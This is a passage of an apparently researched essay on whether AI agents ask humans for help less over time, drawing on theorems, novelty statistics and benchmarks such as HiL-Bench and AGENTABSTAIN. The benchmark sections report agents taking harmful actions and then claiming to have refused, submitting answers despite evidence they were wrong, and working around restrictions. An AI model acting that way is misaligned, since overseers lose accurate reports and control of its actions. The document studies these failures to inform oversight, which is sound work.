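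When T is smaller than about $e^n$, the agent generally can't learn the shapes of the regions. But if the letters form well-separated clusters of equal size, one for each answer, a simpler method has a cost proportional to N log N, where N is the number of possible answers. With 50 standard replies, that is about 200, again ignoring constants, and it doesn't rise with T. In tests on real question-answering data, encodings with more dimensions substantially reduced the total cost. So when letters fall into natural groups, the problem can be much easier than the number of dimensions suggests. These results don't cover an assistant whose replies influence which letters arrive next.

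### The horizon comes first

The formulas for ε and k depend on T, so the designers have to choose both before the first letter arrives. In one dimension, an assistant engaged for a million letters asks random questions at a constant rate of 3.2% from the first letter to the last. One engaged for 100 million letters asks them at a rate of 1%, even at the start, when it knows nothing about the manager. It compensates by being stricter about precedents, with ε at 0.0001 instead of 0.001.

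Within a single engagement, questions about unfamiliar letters should become rarer as precedents fill the space. The random questions, which make up most of the bound, don't become rarer, and a better model doesn't lower their rate unless the designers choose a new value of k.

Plaut and colleagues remark that a standard *doubling trick* removes the need to know T. The agent works in blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and treats each block as a new engagement of known length. The random questions then become rarer over time. In one dimension, their rate drops by about 16% with each block, and the bound on total questions rises by a factor of less than 2.5. The decline isn't steady, because ε also shrinks with each block, so letters that were familiar the day before can become unfamiliar. An assistant that starts each block from scratch also has to rebuild all its precedents.

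The trick works for the number of questions, but it weakens the guarantee of safety. An assistant that doesn't know T treats its first million letters the same way whether it will go on to handle ten million or ten billion. If those letters carry any risk of disaster, total risk no longer tends to zero as T grows. If the disaster is permanent, the expected loss of reward grows in proportion to T, so the guarantee on reward fails as well. The designers can make the early risk small by starting with a long first block. In one dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors, the limits on risk for all the blocks add up to about six times the limit for the first.

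### When the manager changes or the list is wrong

Both papers assume that the mentor's policy is fixed from the start and always gives the same answer in the same situation. If the manager changes a rule, the old precedents stay in the assistant's memory and keep making the old action look familiar, so only random questions can reveal the change. Suppose one letter in a thousand is about broken glassware, the assistant asks about 1% of letters at random, and the manager stops granting refunds for broken glassware. On average, the assistant handles 100,000 more letters before it asks a random question about glassware.

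One answer also isn't enough to make the learner switch to the new rule. If 50 random answers had favoured the old rule over the new one, the learner needs about 50 contrary answers before the two have equal weight, which takes about five million letters at this rate. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent that asks nothing and receives no corrections behaves exactly the same whether or not the person's preferences have changed. A very low query rate can therefore mean that the assistant is still following a rule the manager gave up long ago.

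The agent also needs to know a policy class that contains the manager's policy. Without one, the added risk on each letter the assistant handles alone is still at most Lε, because the check for precedents relies on what the manager actually did. But the learner may be wrong on a fixed share of letters, and the limit on total risk then grows with T instead of shrinking. The assistant may also keep asking questions after wrong proposals at a steady rate.

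Even with the right class, the agent may be impossible to run. It replaces an infinite class with a finite set of policies that approximate it, and under the proof's bound this set can contain up to $(41T)^d$ policies. For a million letters (T) and a VC dimension (d) of 10, that is about 10⁷⁶. Plaut and colleagues chose similarity over Bayesian inference partly because Bayesian inference is often intractable, but this version of the default learner has much the same problem. The second paper says the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggests looking for ways to avoid listing the policies explicitly.

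### Noticing what is unfamiliar

The theorems assume that the agent measures distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they call building one a major open problem. If a real detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar letters, the query rate can't fall below about 1% however long the assistant works, so the number of queries is no longer sublinear. If it treats an unfamiliar letter as familiar, the assistant may act without a relevant precedent, and Lε no longer limits the harm.

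*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested a simple substitute for such a detector in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right wall. In the test levels it could be elsewhere, so an agent that had only learned to run right could miss it. The agent asked for help when it was unusually unsure which action to take. One version asked whenever the probability of its most likely action was lower than it had been in four-fifths of its training steps. A second agent, trained on levels like those in the test, then supplied the action.

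The agent always performed better when it asked in this way than when it had no help, even if it asked very rarely. But it asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been during training. It rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's new position was the real difference from training. The agent could pass the coin without hesitating because it was confident that it should keep running.

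## Tasks that stay new

In all the settings so far, the assistant asks less because new letters come to resemble old ones, or because the manager's answers leave less and less doubt about the rest. A capable assistant may not keep the same work long enough for this to happen. Plaut and colleagues themselves argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new kinds of situation once people put it to use. This suggests an argument that the query rate never falls:

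1. In a new situation, a safe agent has to ask.
2. As agents improve, people give them newer tasks.
3. So the share of new situations does not fall.
4. So the query rate does not fall.

The argument that agents will keep asking for help because tasks stay new works only if "new" means the same thing throughout. When an assistant handles a manager's letters, a letter may be new because no earlier letter reads like it, or because the assistant can't infer from what it has learned what the manager would do. The assistant needs to ask only in the second case, but most of the evidence about novelty counts requests that merely read differently from earlier ones.

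### When every region has its own rule

In the first of their two papers, Plaut and colleagues prove that in one kind of world, a safe agent has to keep asking for help. If the number of queries grows sublinearly in T, the agent's worst-case regret tends to 1 as T grows. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding disaster minus the agent's, so it approaches 1 only if the mentor is almost certain to be safe and the agent is almost certain to fail. The result (Theorem 4.1) holds even if the letters are drawn independently from a uniform distribution and the agent knows every letter in advance.

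Suppose claims run from £0 to £1,000, and divide that range into f equal slices. A separate coin toss for each slice decides whether refunding or refusing is completely safe there, so an answer about one slice doesn't help the agent with the next. The other action is harmless at the edges of a slice and most dangerous in the middle, where the risk of disaster reaches L/(2f). This risk changes gradually enough to satisfy local generalization, the assumption that treating a letter like a similar one does little harm. Because the risk returns to zero at each edge, the safe action can change from one slice to the next without violating this assumption.

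Each wrong action does very little harm, so disaster becomes likely only after many of them. With as many slices as letters, even an agent that was always wrong would avoid disaster with a probability of at least about $e^{-L/2}$, which is 61% when L is 1. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the number of slices grow more slowly than T but faster than the number of queries. The agent then makes no query in most slices, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. The small risks add up until disaster is nearly certain.

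A rough calculation shows how much asking this world requires. Suppose L is 1 and there are twice as many slices as queries. The assistant can settle about half the slices, so it guesses wrongly on about a quarter of all letters. If r is the query rate, the risks add up to about 1/(32r), and the chance of disaster is about $1 - e^{-1/(32r)}$:

| Query rate | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
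| 3% | 65% |
| 1% | 96% |

T does not appear in the formula, so however long the assistant works, it has to ask about the same share of letters to stay equally safe. A manager with a single refund limit, as in the previous section's example, is far easier to learn from, so the assistant could ask about a smaller share of letters over a longer horizon under the same limit on added risk.

The two cases differ in how many policies the manager might have. The positive results require a policy class with a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, and Theorem 4.1 drops that requirement. With f slices, every combination of rules is possible, so the VC dimension is f, which grows without limit as T grows. Similarity between letters does not make up for this growth.

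However, every claim in this world is still between £0 and £1,000, so none is outside the familiar range. If the number of slices were fixed, the assistant could ask once in each and then stop. The theorem instead uses a world with more slices for each longer horizon. It therefore supports the worry only if longer or more ambitious jobs bring many more unrelated rules.

### When the territory grows

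New work can also take the assistant outside the range it knows. The bound in the second paper by Plaut and colleagues allows for this through D, the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. In n dimensions, the limit on questions about unfamiliar letters is proportional to $D^n/\varepsilon^n$, with ε, the threshold for precedents, set to $T^{-1/(n+1)}$. If D grows as $T^c$, then

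$$\frac{D^n}{\varepsilon^n} = T^{cn}\cdot T^{n/(n+1)}.$$

This is sublinear only if cn + n/(n + 1) is below 1, which means

$$c < \frac{1}{n(n+1)}.$$

In one dimension, D has to grow more slowly than the square root of T. In ten dimensions, c has to be below 1/110. The paper's final theorem, which is slightly looser for readability, halves these limits on c.

The designers could allow faster growth by shrinking ε more slowly as T rises and asking more random questions to compensate. Any c below 1/n would then keep the bound sublinear. But they would have to know c in advance, and near that limit the guarantee of safety would improve extremely slowly with T. The table shows how much D can grow when the number of letters grows a thousandfold:

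| Dimension n | Limit on growth in D, with the paper's ε | Limit on growth in D, with ε adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 10 | 6% | 2-fold |
| 100 | 0.07% | 7% |

These figures assume a finite Littlestone dimension. The alternative assumption, smoothness, is harder to satisfy when new kinds of letters keep arriving, because it compares every letter with one fixed baseline distribution.

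Since these are upper bounds, the agent may still ask rarely when D grows faster. If claims get larger but the other nine features of a letter hardly change, the letters spread out along a line instead of filling a ten-dimensional space, and far fewer of them are unfamiliar. But if a constant share of letters is further than ε from every precedent, the agent asks about every letter in that share, even when it would have guessed correctly.

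### A long tail or a moving frontier

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, examined records of words in texts, songs people played online, edits to Wikipedia pages, and tags people attached to photographs and bookmarks. In all four, the number of distinct items among the first N grew roughly as $N^\beta$, with β below 1. This pattern, called *Heaps' law*, implies that the chance of the next item being new falls in proportion to $N^{\beta-1}$.

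*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) reports a β of 0.45 for texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and 0.78 for tags on del.icio.us, a bookmarking site. The law doesn't hold from the start. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018) explains that nearly every word is new at the beginning of a text, and growth slows only later.

Suppose the firm's letters come in kinds that follow this law, with exactly $N^\beta$ kinds among the first N letters, and the assistant needs one answer for each kind. This is a fixed world with a *long tail*, meaning a great many rare kinds. Now suppose instead that there is also a *moving frontier*: 5% of letters always come from work that the firm has never done before, and each of these needs its own answer. The query rates are:

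| | Near letter 1,000 | Near letter 1,000,000 | Near letter 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail, β = 0.45 | 1.0% | 0.02% | 0.0005% |
| Long tail, β = 0.78 | 17% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Long tail, β = 0.78, with a 5% frontier | 21% | 8.6% | 5.8% |

In the long-tailed worlds, the assistant never runs out of new kinds of letter, but its query rate still tends to zero. In worlds with a frontier, the rate can't fall below 5%. The two kinds of world are hard to tell apart early on, because most of the questions during the first thousand letters come from the tail in both.

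In practice, the assistant's work is likely to change in steps, as when the firm switches it from refunds to supply contracts. If each line of work has its own long tail of rare kinds of letter, the rate of asking rises after every switch and then declines again. With β at 0.78, a line of work that lasts 10,000 letters brings about 1,300 kinds, so the assistant asks for help with about 13% of the letters. One that lasts a million letters brings about 48,000 kinds, so the assistant asks about 4.8% of the time. A better assistant could ask more often, because the firm might give it new work sooner, or less often, because it might get through far more letters before the work changes.

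Tria and colleagues also model what separates a long tail from a frontier. The model starts with an urn of coloured balls. After each draw, the ball goes back with ρ copies of itself. If its colour has never come up before, ν + 1 balls of new colours go in as well. The copies represent habit, and the new colours represent possibilities that a discovery opens up. For example, the firm's first hospital contract may lead to letters about sterile packaging and public tenders.

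The number of different colours drawn after N draws grows as $N^{\nu/\rho}$ if ν is less than ρ, and in proportion to N if ν is greater than ρ. With ρ at 10 and ν at 8, the exponent is 0.8 and new colours become rare. With ν at 12, the model's rules imply that new colours settle at 2/13 of all draws, or about 15%. A modest change in how many possibilities each discovery opens up can therefore determine whether the rate of novelty falls to zero. The rate declined in all four of the real records, but none of them concerned work that people hand to agents.

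### Requests that don't repeat

Google's search engine seems to be a counterexample to Heaps' law. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2022), Google said that 25% of searches in 2007 were ones it had never seen before. The share it gave in 2013 was 15%, and it was still giving that figure in 2022. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that Google's John Mueller later told a conference the share was still around 15%. Mueller had expected people to eventually repeat the same searches, and he attributed the steady figure to life continuing to change.

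The share of new queries may be steady partly because of how Google counts them. In *That 25% New Queries Figure?*, Schwartz quotes Matt Cutts of Google as saying that the early estimate of 20–25% was accurate if queries were compared with those from roughly the previous month. Comparing with only the past month would give a steady share even if queries came from a fixed, long-tailed distribution, because the set of old queries never grows. If the later 15% comes from a comparison with every search ever made, it is much better evidence of a frontier.

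People's requests to chatbots repeat even less. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 of users' comparisons of language models on its site from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any prompt from an earlier day. The share fell at first, then settled between 70% and 80%. Arena represented each prompt as a list of numbers and counted two as duplicates if their cosine similarity, a standard measure of closeness, was at least 0.7. It chose this threshold by judging which pairs in a set of examples were the same request.

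An assistant can often reuse an answer for a different request. For example, a claim for a cracked flask and a complaint about a leaking pump may both call for a refund. The 75% is therefore a poor measure of how many prompts would need a new decision from a mentor. Google also returns results for searches it has never seen, without asking anyone what they mean. This shows that a new request isn't necessarily unanswerable, but not that guessing would be safe for the firm, since a bad search result usually does little harm.

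### Whether better agents get newer work

There is little direct evidence that people give better agents newer tasks. The Anthropic transcripts described earlier show staff giving Claude Code somewhat more complex work over six months, but complex work may still be familiar. AI had not raised the share of new searches, though Mueller thought it might have. On Arena's site, the share of new prompts fell when OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o in August 2024, because many users tried the same test questions, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Searches and chatbot prompts are weak evidence about the work that firms delegate.

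Even if better agents get newer tasks, new work can become a smaller share of what they do. Suppose the firm gives the assistant one new line of work every year and leaves it in charge of the old ones, and each line brings the same number of letters. In the tenth year, only a tenth of its letters come from new work. If new work instead doubles the total number of letters every year, half of each year's letters are new. The share stays constant only if new work grows as fast as the total.

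Once refunds are routine, the firm could also hand them to a cheaper program and keep the capable assistant for disputes and contracts. The assistant's query rate could then rise even as the firm's total number of questions falls.

### A world bigger than the agent

Some researchers in *continual learning*, the study of agents that never finish learning, think novelty has a deeper source. The *big world hypothesis* of Javed and Sutton (2024), as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Javed and Sutton suggest this will remain true even as computing power grows exponentially, partly because better sensors produce more detailed data, which is harder to simulate. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with a view it finds in much recent work, that a learned simulator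 could come to reflect the complexity of reality.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, formalize the hypothesis by treating the agent as a small computation inside a larger one. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that change colour according to their neighbours. An agent that is part of the grid is always smaller than the grid, whatever its capacity. They show that any agent that stops learning in this setting performs worse than it could.

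But they measure performance by *interactivity*, which rewards an agent for behaviour that keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from its past. An agent with that goal has to keep learning almost by definition, whereas the firm's assistant could do well by handling the same letters correctly for years. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) likewise lists "an optimal finite capacity agent should never stop learning" among the properties a good test environment should have. These papers describe what a big world would be like but don't show that a firm's correspondence is one.

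An agent can also keep learning without asking. The assistant may learn about delivery times from shipping records and about clients from their replies. But in the models behind the theorems, it can't learn from these sources what the manager would do.

A small agent may still have to keep asking because it can't remember everything. In a long-tailed world, the frequency of a kind of letter falls as a power of its rank, which is known as *Zipf's law*. With β at 0.78, the 10,000 most common kinds account for about 94% of letters. An assistant with room for only those answers would have to ask about the other 6% forever, even if the manager had answered the same questions before. Room for a million kinds would lower this to 1.7%. Limited capacity therefore sets a minimum rate of asking, which is lower for a more capable agent. Old letters take little space to store, so this limit matters more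 for an agent that has to fit the manager's habits into a model of fixed size.

### Doubt about the manager instead of new letters

The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues shows that an agent can keep meeting new situations without constantly asking for help. Their bound on its queries holds in any environment, including one where every letter is unlike all the earlier ones. The bound doesn't depend on the number of new situations, because the imitator asks only when its leading candidates for the manager's policy disagree. If they all predict that the manager sends any legal threat to the lawyers, the imitator doesn't need to ask about the first legal threat from a Brazilian customs broker.

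The worry can return because w, the prior weight of the manager's true policy, shrinks as the number of rules grows. If the manager has m unrelated yes-or-no rules, the list needs $2^m$ candidates to cover every combination. If these start out equally likely, w is $2^{-m}$, so each additional rule halves w and multiplies the imitator's bound by at least 16. In a world of 31,623 slices with one such rule each, w would be about $10^{-9{,}500}$. The actual number of questions could be much smaller than the bound, since one answer per rule would be enough, but it would still grow with the number of rules.

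This bound and Theorem 4.1 can both be true because they fix different things first. Cohen and colleagues fix the manager's policy and then let the number of letters grow, so the questions eventually become rare, however small w is. Plaut and colleagues fix the number of letters and then choose a manager so complicated that the assistant doesn't have time to learn enough.

If new tasks kept bringing unrelated rules forever, the imitator would fail completely, because a finite program can't contain an endless list of arbitrary answers. No candidate would match the manager, and realizability would fail. But managers are finite too, so when they meet a new kind of contract, they presumably decide from habits and principles they already had, which an assistant could in principle learn. This is a good reason to expect the query rate to fall eventually, but not to expect it to fall within any useful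 time. Christiano's 2021 guess about the complexity of a person implied about 10¹⁴ questions, even if the number grew only logarithmically.

### New tasks from familiar parts

New work often consists of familiar parts. A supply contract may combine a delivery schedule, a penalty clause and a warranty, all of which the assistant has seen before. If the manager's view of a contract depends only on their view of each clause, answers about 50 clauses would cover every contract made from them. But a penalty clause and an indemnity clause may each be acceptable alone and ruinous together. Fifty clauses form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and if any of these combinations can need its own rule, the assistant may have to ask about many of them.

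New combinations also appear faster than new items. *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (Di Bona, Bellina and colleagues, 2023) counted new pairs and triples of consecutive items in people's listening histories, in books and in the titles of scientific papers. Their numbers followed Heaps' law too, generally with higher exponents than for single items. Two listeners who discovered new songs at the same rate could differ greatly in how often they heard new pairs. Exponents were higher for scientific titles than for books, and Di Bona and colleagues suggest this is partly because science tends to advance by combining existing concepts.

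The number of questions therefore depends on how often combinations of parts affect the manager's decisions. If they rarely do, the query rate can follow the slower growth in new parts. If they often do, the rate follows the growth in new combinations, which still declines in these records, but later. Consecutive words are only a rough stand-in for clauses, since a pair of words is usually new for reasons unrelated to what the words mean together.

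### What pretraining makes familiar

An assistant that runs on a language model has been trained on many contracts before it sees the firm's first one. The head start in the theorems is different because it consists of recorded answers from the mentor. General training doesn't show what this manager would do, but it can rule out policies that hardly any manager would have and help the assistant see which differences between letters matter.

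In the moving-frontier model, the lowest possible query rate is the share of letters that come from new work multiplied by the share of those that the assistant can't work out for itself. If 5% of letters are new and the assistant can work out none of them, the floor is 5%. A better model that can work out nine in ten would lower the floor to 0.5%. But if the firm then gives the assistant more unfamiliar work, so that 30% of its letters are new, the floor rises to 3%. Step 2 of the argument can therefore hold without step 4, because the assistant has six times as much new work and still asks less than before. The drop would have been much larger if the share of new letters had stayed at 5%.

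Pretraining can also make the assistant treat a letter as familiar when it shouldn't. For example, a clause may look standard but mean something unusual under the firm's insurance policy. The assistant would then ask for help less often even though it had learned nothing about what the manager would do, much like the CoinRun agent that ran confidently past the coin.

### When the manager doesn't know either

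On truly new work, the manager may know no more than the assistant. The guarantees then offer little, because they compare the assistant with the manager. Suppose each of the manager's decisions about an unfamiliar kind of contract has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the firm. After a thousand such decisions, the chance of ruin is 63%, yet an assistant that asked every time would have no regret. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor is almost certain to cause a disaster eventually. They think high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses without one.

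A manager's ignorance can raise or lower the query rate. If the manager decides by tossing a coin, nobody finds out which contracts are good. The imitator eventually stops asking and tosses the coin itself, while the learner designed by Sekhari and colleagues may keep asking forever.

A manager can be a safe mentor without knowing the answer, for example by declining any contract that nobody at the firm understands. An agent that imitates the manager would learn to decline these contracts too, so its questions would become rare, but the firm would never take on the new work. Even Kosoy's agent, which can outdo its mentor, could not learn that signing is safe unless the manager signed at least a few of these contracts.

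## How often present AI agents ask, and whether they ask when they should

Current AI agents don't run any of the algorithms in the theorems. Most are language models with tools, one of which may let them ask a person questions. Researchers can count the questions, but a falling count has several possible causes. The firm's assistant may have learned more about what the manager wants. It may have become overconfident and stopped noticing what it doesn't know. Its developers may have trained it not to interrupt people, or the manager may have told it not to. An agent can also ask less because its designers fixed the rate in advance, as with the Golden Handcuffs agent's random trigger.

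### Needed questions and wasted ones

Two measures help to separate these causes. *Ask recall* is the share of needed questions that the agent asks, and *ask precision* is the share of asked questions that were needed. Suppose 80 letters in 1,000 need an answer from the manager, and two assistants each ask 100 questions. The better assistant asks about 60 of the 80 letters, so its recall is 60/80, or 75%, and its precision is 60/100, or 60%. The worse one asks about only 12 of them, so its recall is 15% and its precision is 12%. Both have a query rate of 10%, but the better assistant wrongly handles 20 letters alone, while the worse one wrongly handles 68.

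If the assistant asks about each letter at most once,

$$\text{query rate} = \text{share of decisions that need a question} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

The rate can therefore fall because fewer decisions need a question, because the assistant wastes fewer questions, or because it misses more of the ones it needs. Each of these changes could cut the better assistant's questions from 100 to 75:

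| What changes | Letters that need the manager | Questions asked | Needed questions asked | Needed questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| It can work out more answers itself | 60 | 75 | 45 | 15 |
| It wastes fewer questions | 80 | 75 | 60 | 20 |
| It misses more | 80 | 75 | 45 | 35 |

An overconfident assistant and one trained not to interrupt would both fail more often to ask when they should, the first because it doesn't notice that anything is missing and the second because it may notice but carry on anyway.

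Calculating recall requires knowing which questions the agent needed to ask. That depends partly on the agent, since a better model might find an answer in old correspondence that a weaker model would have to ask for. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by removing information that no model could recover on its own.

### Tasks that nobody can finish without asking

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adapts 300 tasks from two existing benchmarks. Half are changes to large software projects, and half are questions that the agent answers by querying a database. Annotators planted three to five *blockers* in each task, 1,131 in all. A blocker is a gap that prevents a correct solution and can't be filled by searching or guessing. About 42% of the blockers are missing values, for example when the agent must count "quick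 pit stops" but isn't told how quick they must be. Another 36% are requests with several reasonable readings, and 22% are instructions that contradict each other.

The agent asks questions through a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. A separate language model compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise, it returns only "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without the tool and at least one model came close to a 90% success rate when given all the answers in advance.

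Agents discover most of the blockers only after they start working. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not inspect the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions at the start.

The results for four models from early 2026 are below. A model solves a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and type of task | Questions per task | Recall | Precision | Solved with all answers supplied | Solved when it has to ask |
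|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, database | 1.0 | 14% | 55% | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 1.7 | 23% | 54% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 6.6 | 59% | 36% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 4.5 | 61% | 54% | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 1.5 | 24% | 57% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 1.8 | 27% | 52% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 2.7 | 36% | 48% | 85% | 5% |
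| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 4.7 | 35% | 26% | 69% | 9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 asked about as many questions per task in both domains, but its questions were less useful on the software tasks, where its precision was half as high and it found far fewer of the blockers. More than half of the two GPT models' questions were good, but they asked fewer than two per task when nearly four were needed.

Even moderately good recall leads to poor results, because the agent has to resolve every blocker. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, it would ask about all four in only 14% of attempts.

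Trinh and colleagues also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely detected that information was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes detected a problem but failed to act on it. When Opus had the tool on the database tasks, the classifier found 20 cases in which Opus pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of them, Opus submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that it was wrong. Twenty cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that an agent can notice a gap without asking about it.

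### How training sets the willingness to ask

Trinh and colleagues then trained an open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task, it also earned points equal to the fraction of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one therefore adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and asking raises the score on average if the chance of success is above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.55), or about 15%.

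Raising the penalty from 0.1 points to 1 point would raise that threshold to 65%. The same model, with the same knowledge, would then have an incentive not to ask about most of the things it is unsure of. Its query rate would fall because the training penalty had changed, and someone who saw only the lower rate might mistake it for greater competence.

The training improved both recall and precision on tasks the model hadn't seen. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about software, and vice versa. Willingness to ask is therefore at least partly a general habit that training can strengthen or weaken.

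Instructions alone seem to be a cruder method. In experiments reported in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models that had only been prompted to ask either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training can also make questions both rarer and more useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that a small model trained to ask on behalf of other agents asked significantly fewer questions than an off-the-shelf one. With its help, the average success rate of agents running on Qwen3-32B rose slightly, from 18.7% to 21.2%.

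### Newer models on the same tasks

HiL-Bench keeps the number of needed questions fixed, so it allows a fair comparison of successive models. The paper's full results give recall and precision for several later versions, and the formula above converts these into an approximate number of questions. Trinh and colleagues counted the questions for four models, and the formula reproduces their counts almost exactly.

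| Model | Questions per software task | Questions per database task | Recall, all tasks | Precision, all tasks | Solved, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.5 | 1.0 | 18% | 56% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 25% | 53% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 4.5 | about 3.0 | 53% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 49% | 40% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 4.6 | about 5.8 | 50% | 36% | 27% |

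From GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.5, the number of questions tripled and the success rate rose sevenfold, while precision hardly changed. GPT-5.5 did better largely because it asked more. Claude Opus 4.7 also asked more than its predecessor on the database tasks, but most of the extra questions were wasted.

The trend has continued with the newest models. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gives scores that appear to be the share of tasks solved. They aren't comparable with the paper's scores, because some older models score much higher on the leaderboard. Scores for GPT models rose from 4% (GPT-5.3 Codex) to 40% (GPT-5.5) and 65% (GPT-6 Astra), and scores for Claude models rose from 38% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 59% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 77% (Claude Fable 5.2). Muse Wonder 1.0 has the top score, 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored lower than the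 models before them, though by little more than the margin of error.

The leaderboard doesn't list the number of questions, but a successful attempt normally needs at least about four, because the tool answers at most one blocker per question. Models that solve three-quarters of the tasks must therefore often ask several times as many questions as GPT-5.3 Codex did. When only a person knows the missing information, more capable models have so far asked more questions. This trend can't continue indefinitely, since an agent with perfect recall and precision would ask 3.8 questions per task, fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 asked.

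These gains may overstate progress in judgment. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so later models may have trained on them or on similar ones. The agent also has instructions to ask an available, knowledgeable person when it can't resolve something, so a model could score higher just by following instructions better. The manager's assistant may have no such instructions.

Agents' skill at asking for help still lags behind their other skills. Half the HiL-Bench tasks come from a software benchmark. On a newer version of that benchmark, with nothing removed from the tasks, Scale Labs reports scores of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.2% for Gemini 4 Argon. On HiL-Bench, they score 57% and 62%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the tasks and some of the surrounding software differ.

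### Tasks where the agent may need to stop

Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent avoids asking for help when nothing is wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, test this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one version of each task, while the other contains a single change that should lead it to refuse or ask for clarification. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a law. In the changed version, the file's record gives the year as 2024 but the official registry gives 2025.

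An agent scores only if it handles both versions of a task correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts with probability p regardless of the task gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and correctly stopped on 59% of the others.

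The remaining 41% of stop tasks had three outcomes. In 18% of all stop tasks, the agent avoided the harmful action but didn't clearly say that it had refused or needed an answer. A manager wouldn't count that as a query, and the task might sit unfinished without anyone knowing. In 20%, the agent took the harmful action, and in another 3% it took the action and then claimed to have refused. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

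The agents often had the information they needed to stop. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned evidence of it. Plaut and colleagues' agents always ask when their distance check flags a letter, but a language model can read a warning and continue. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, also reports that the company's models often worked around a restriction when they could have stopped.

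The models also weren't more careful when more was at stake. They correctly stopped on 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. The kind of problem mattered more. Models handled both versions correctly in 67% of pairs when the changed version lacked a necessary tool, but in only 28% when it contained conflicting evidence. The firm's assistant might therefore reliably report that it can't open the accounts, but miss a conflict between two invoices.

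Liu and colleagues also compare model generations, and their results are less encouraging than HiL-Bench's. For pairs where a model completed the ordinary version, they measure how often it stopped on the changed one. This figure fell from 66.5% for GPT-5 to 59.8% for GPT-5.5, and from 50.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 42.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude and Gemini models improved, but those comparisons are between small, cheap models and larger ones, so they don't isolate the effect of a new generation. GPT-5.5 was far better than GPT-5.4 at asking on HiL-Bench but slightly worse at stopping in this test, so progress on one kind of test evidently doesn't always carry over to others.

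### When an answer comes too late

Even a well-chosen question can come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They used 84 tasks from which a piece of information had been removed, and supplied the missing piece at a fixed point in the agent's work instead of waiting for the agent to ask. The table gives the share solved in at least one of three attempts, for a set of short tasks in which agents use various software tools. A missing *goal* means the agent doesn't know what to produce, and a missing *input* means it doesn't know which data to use.

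| When the agent got the answer | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
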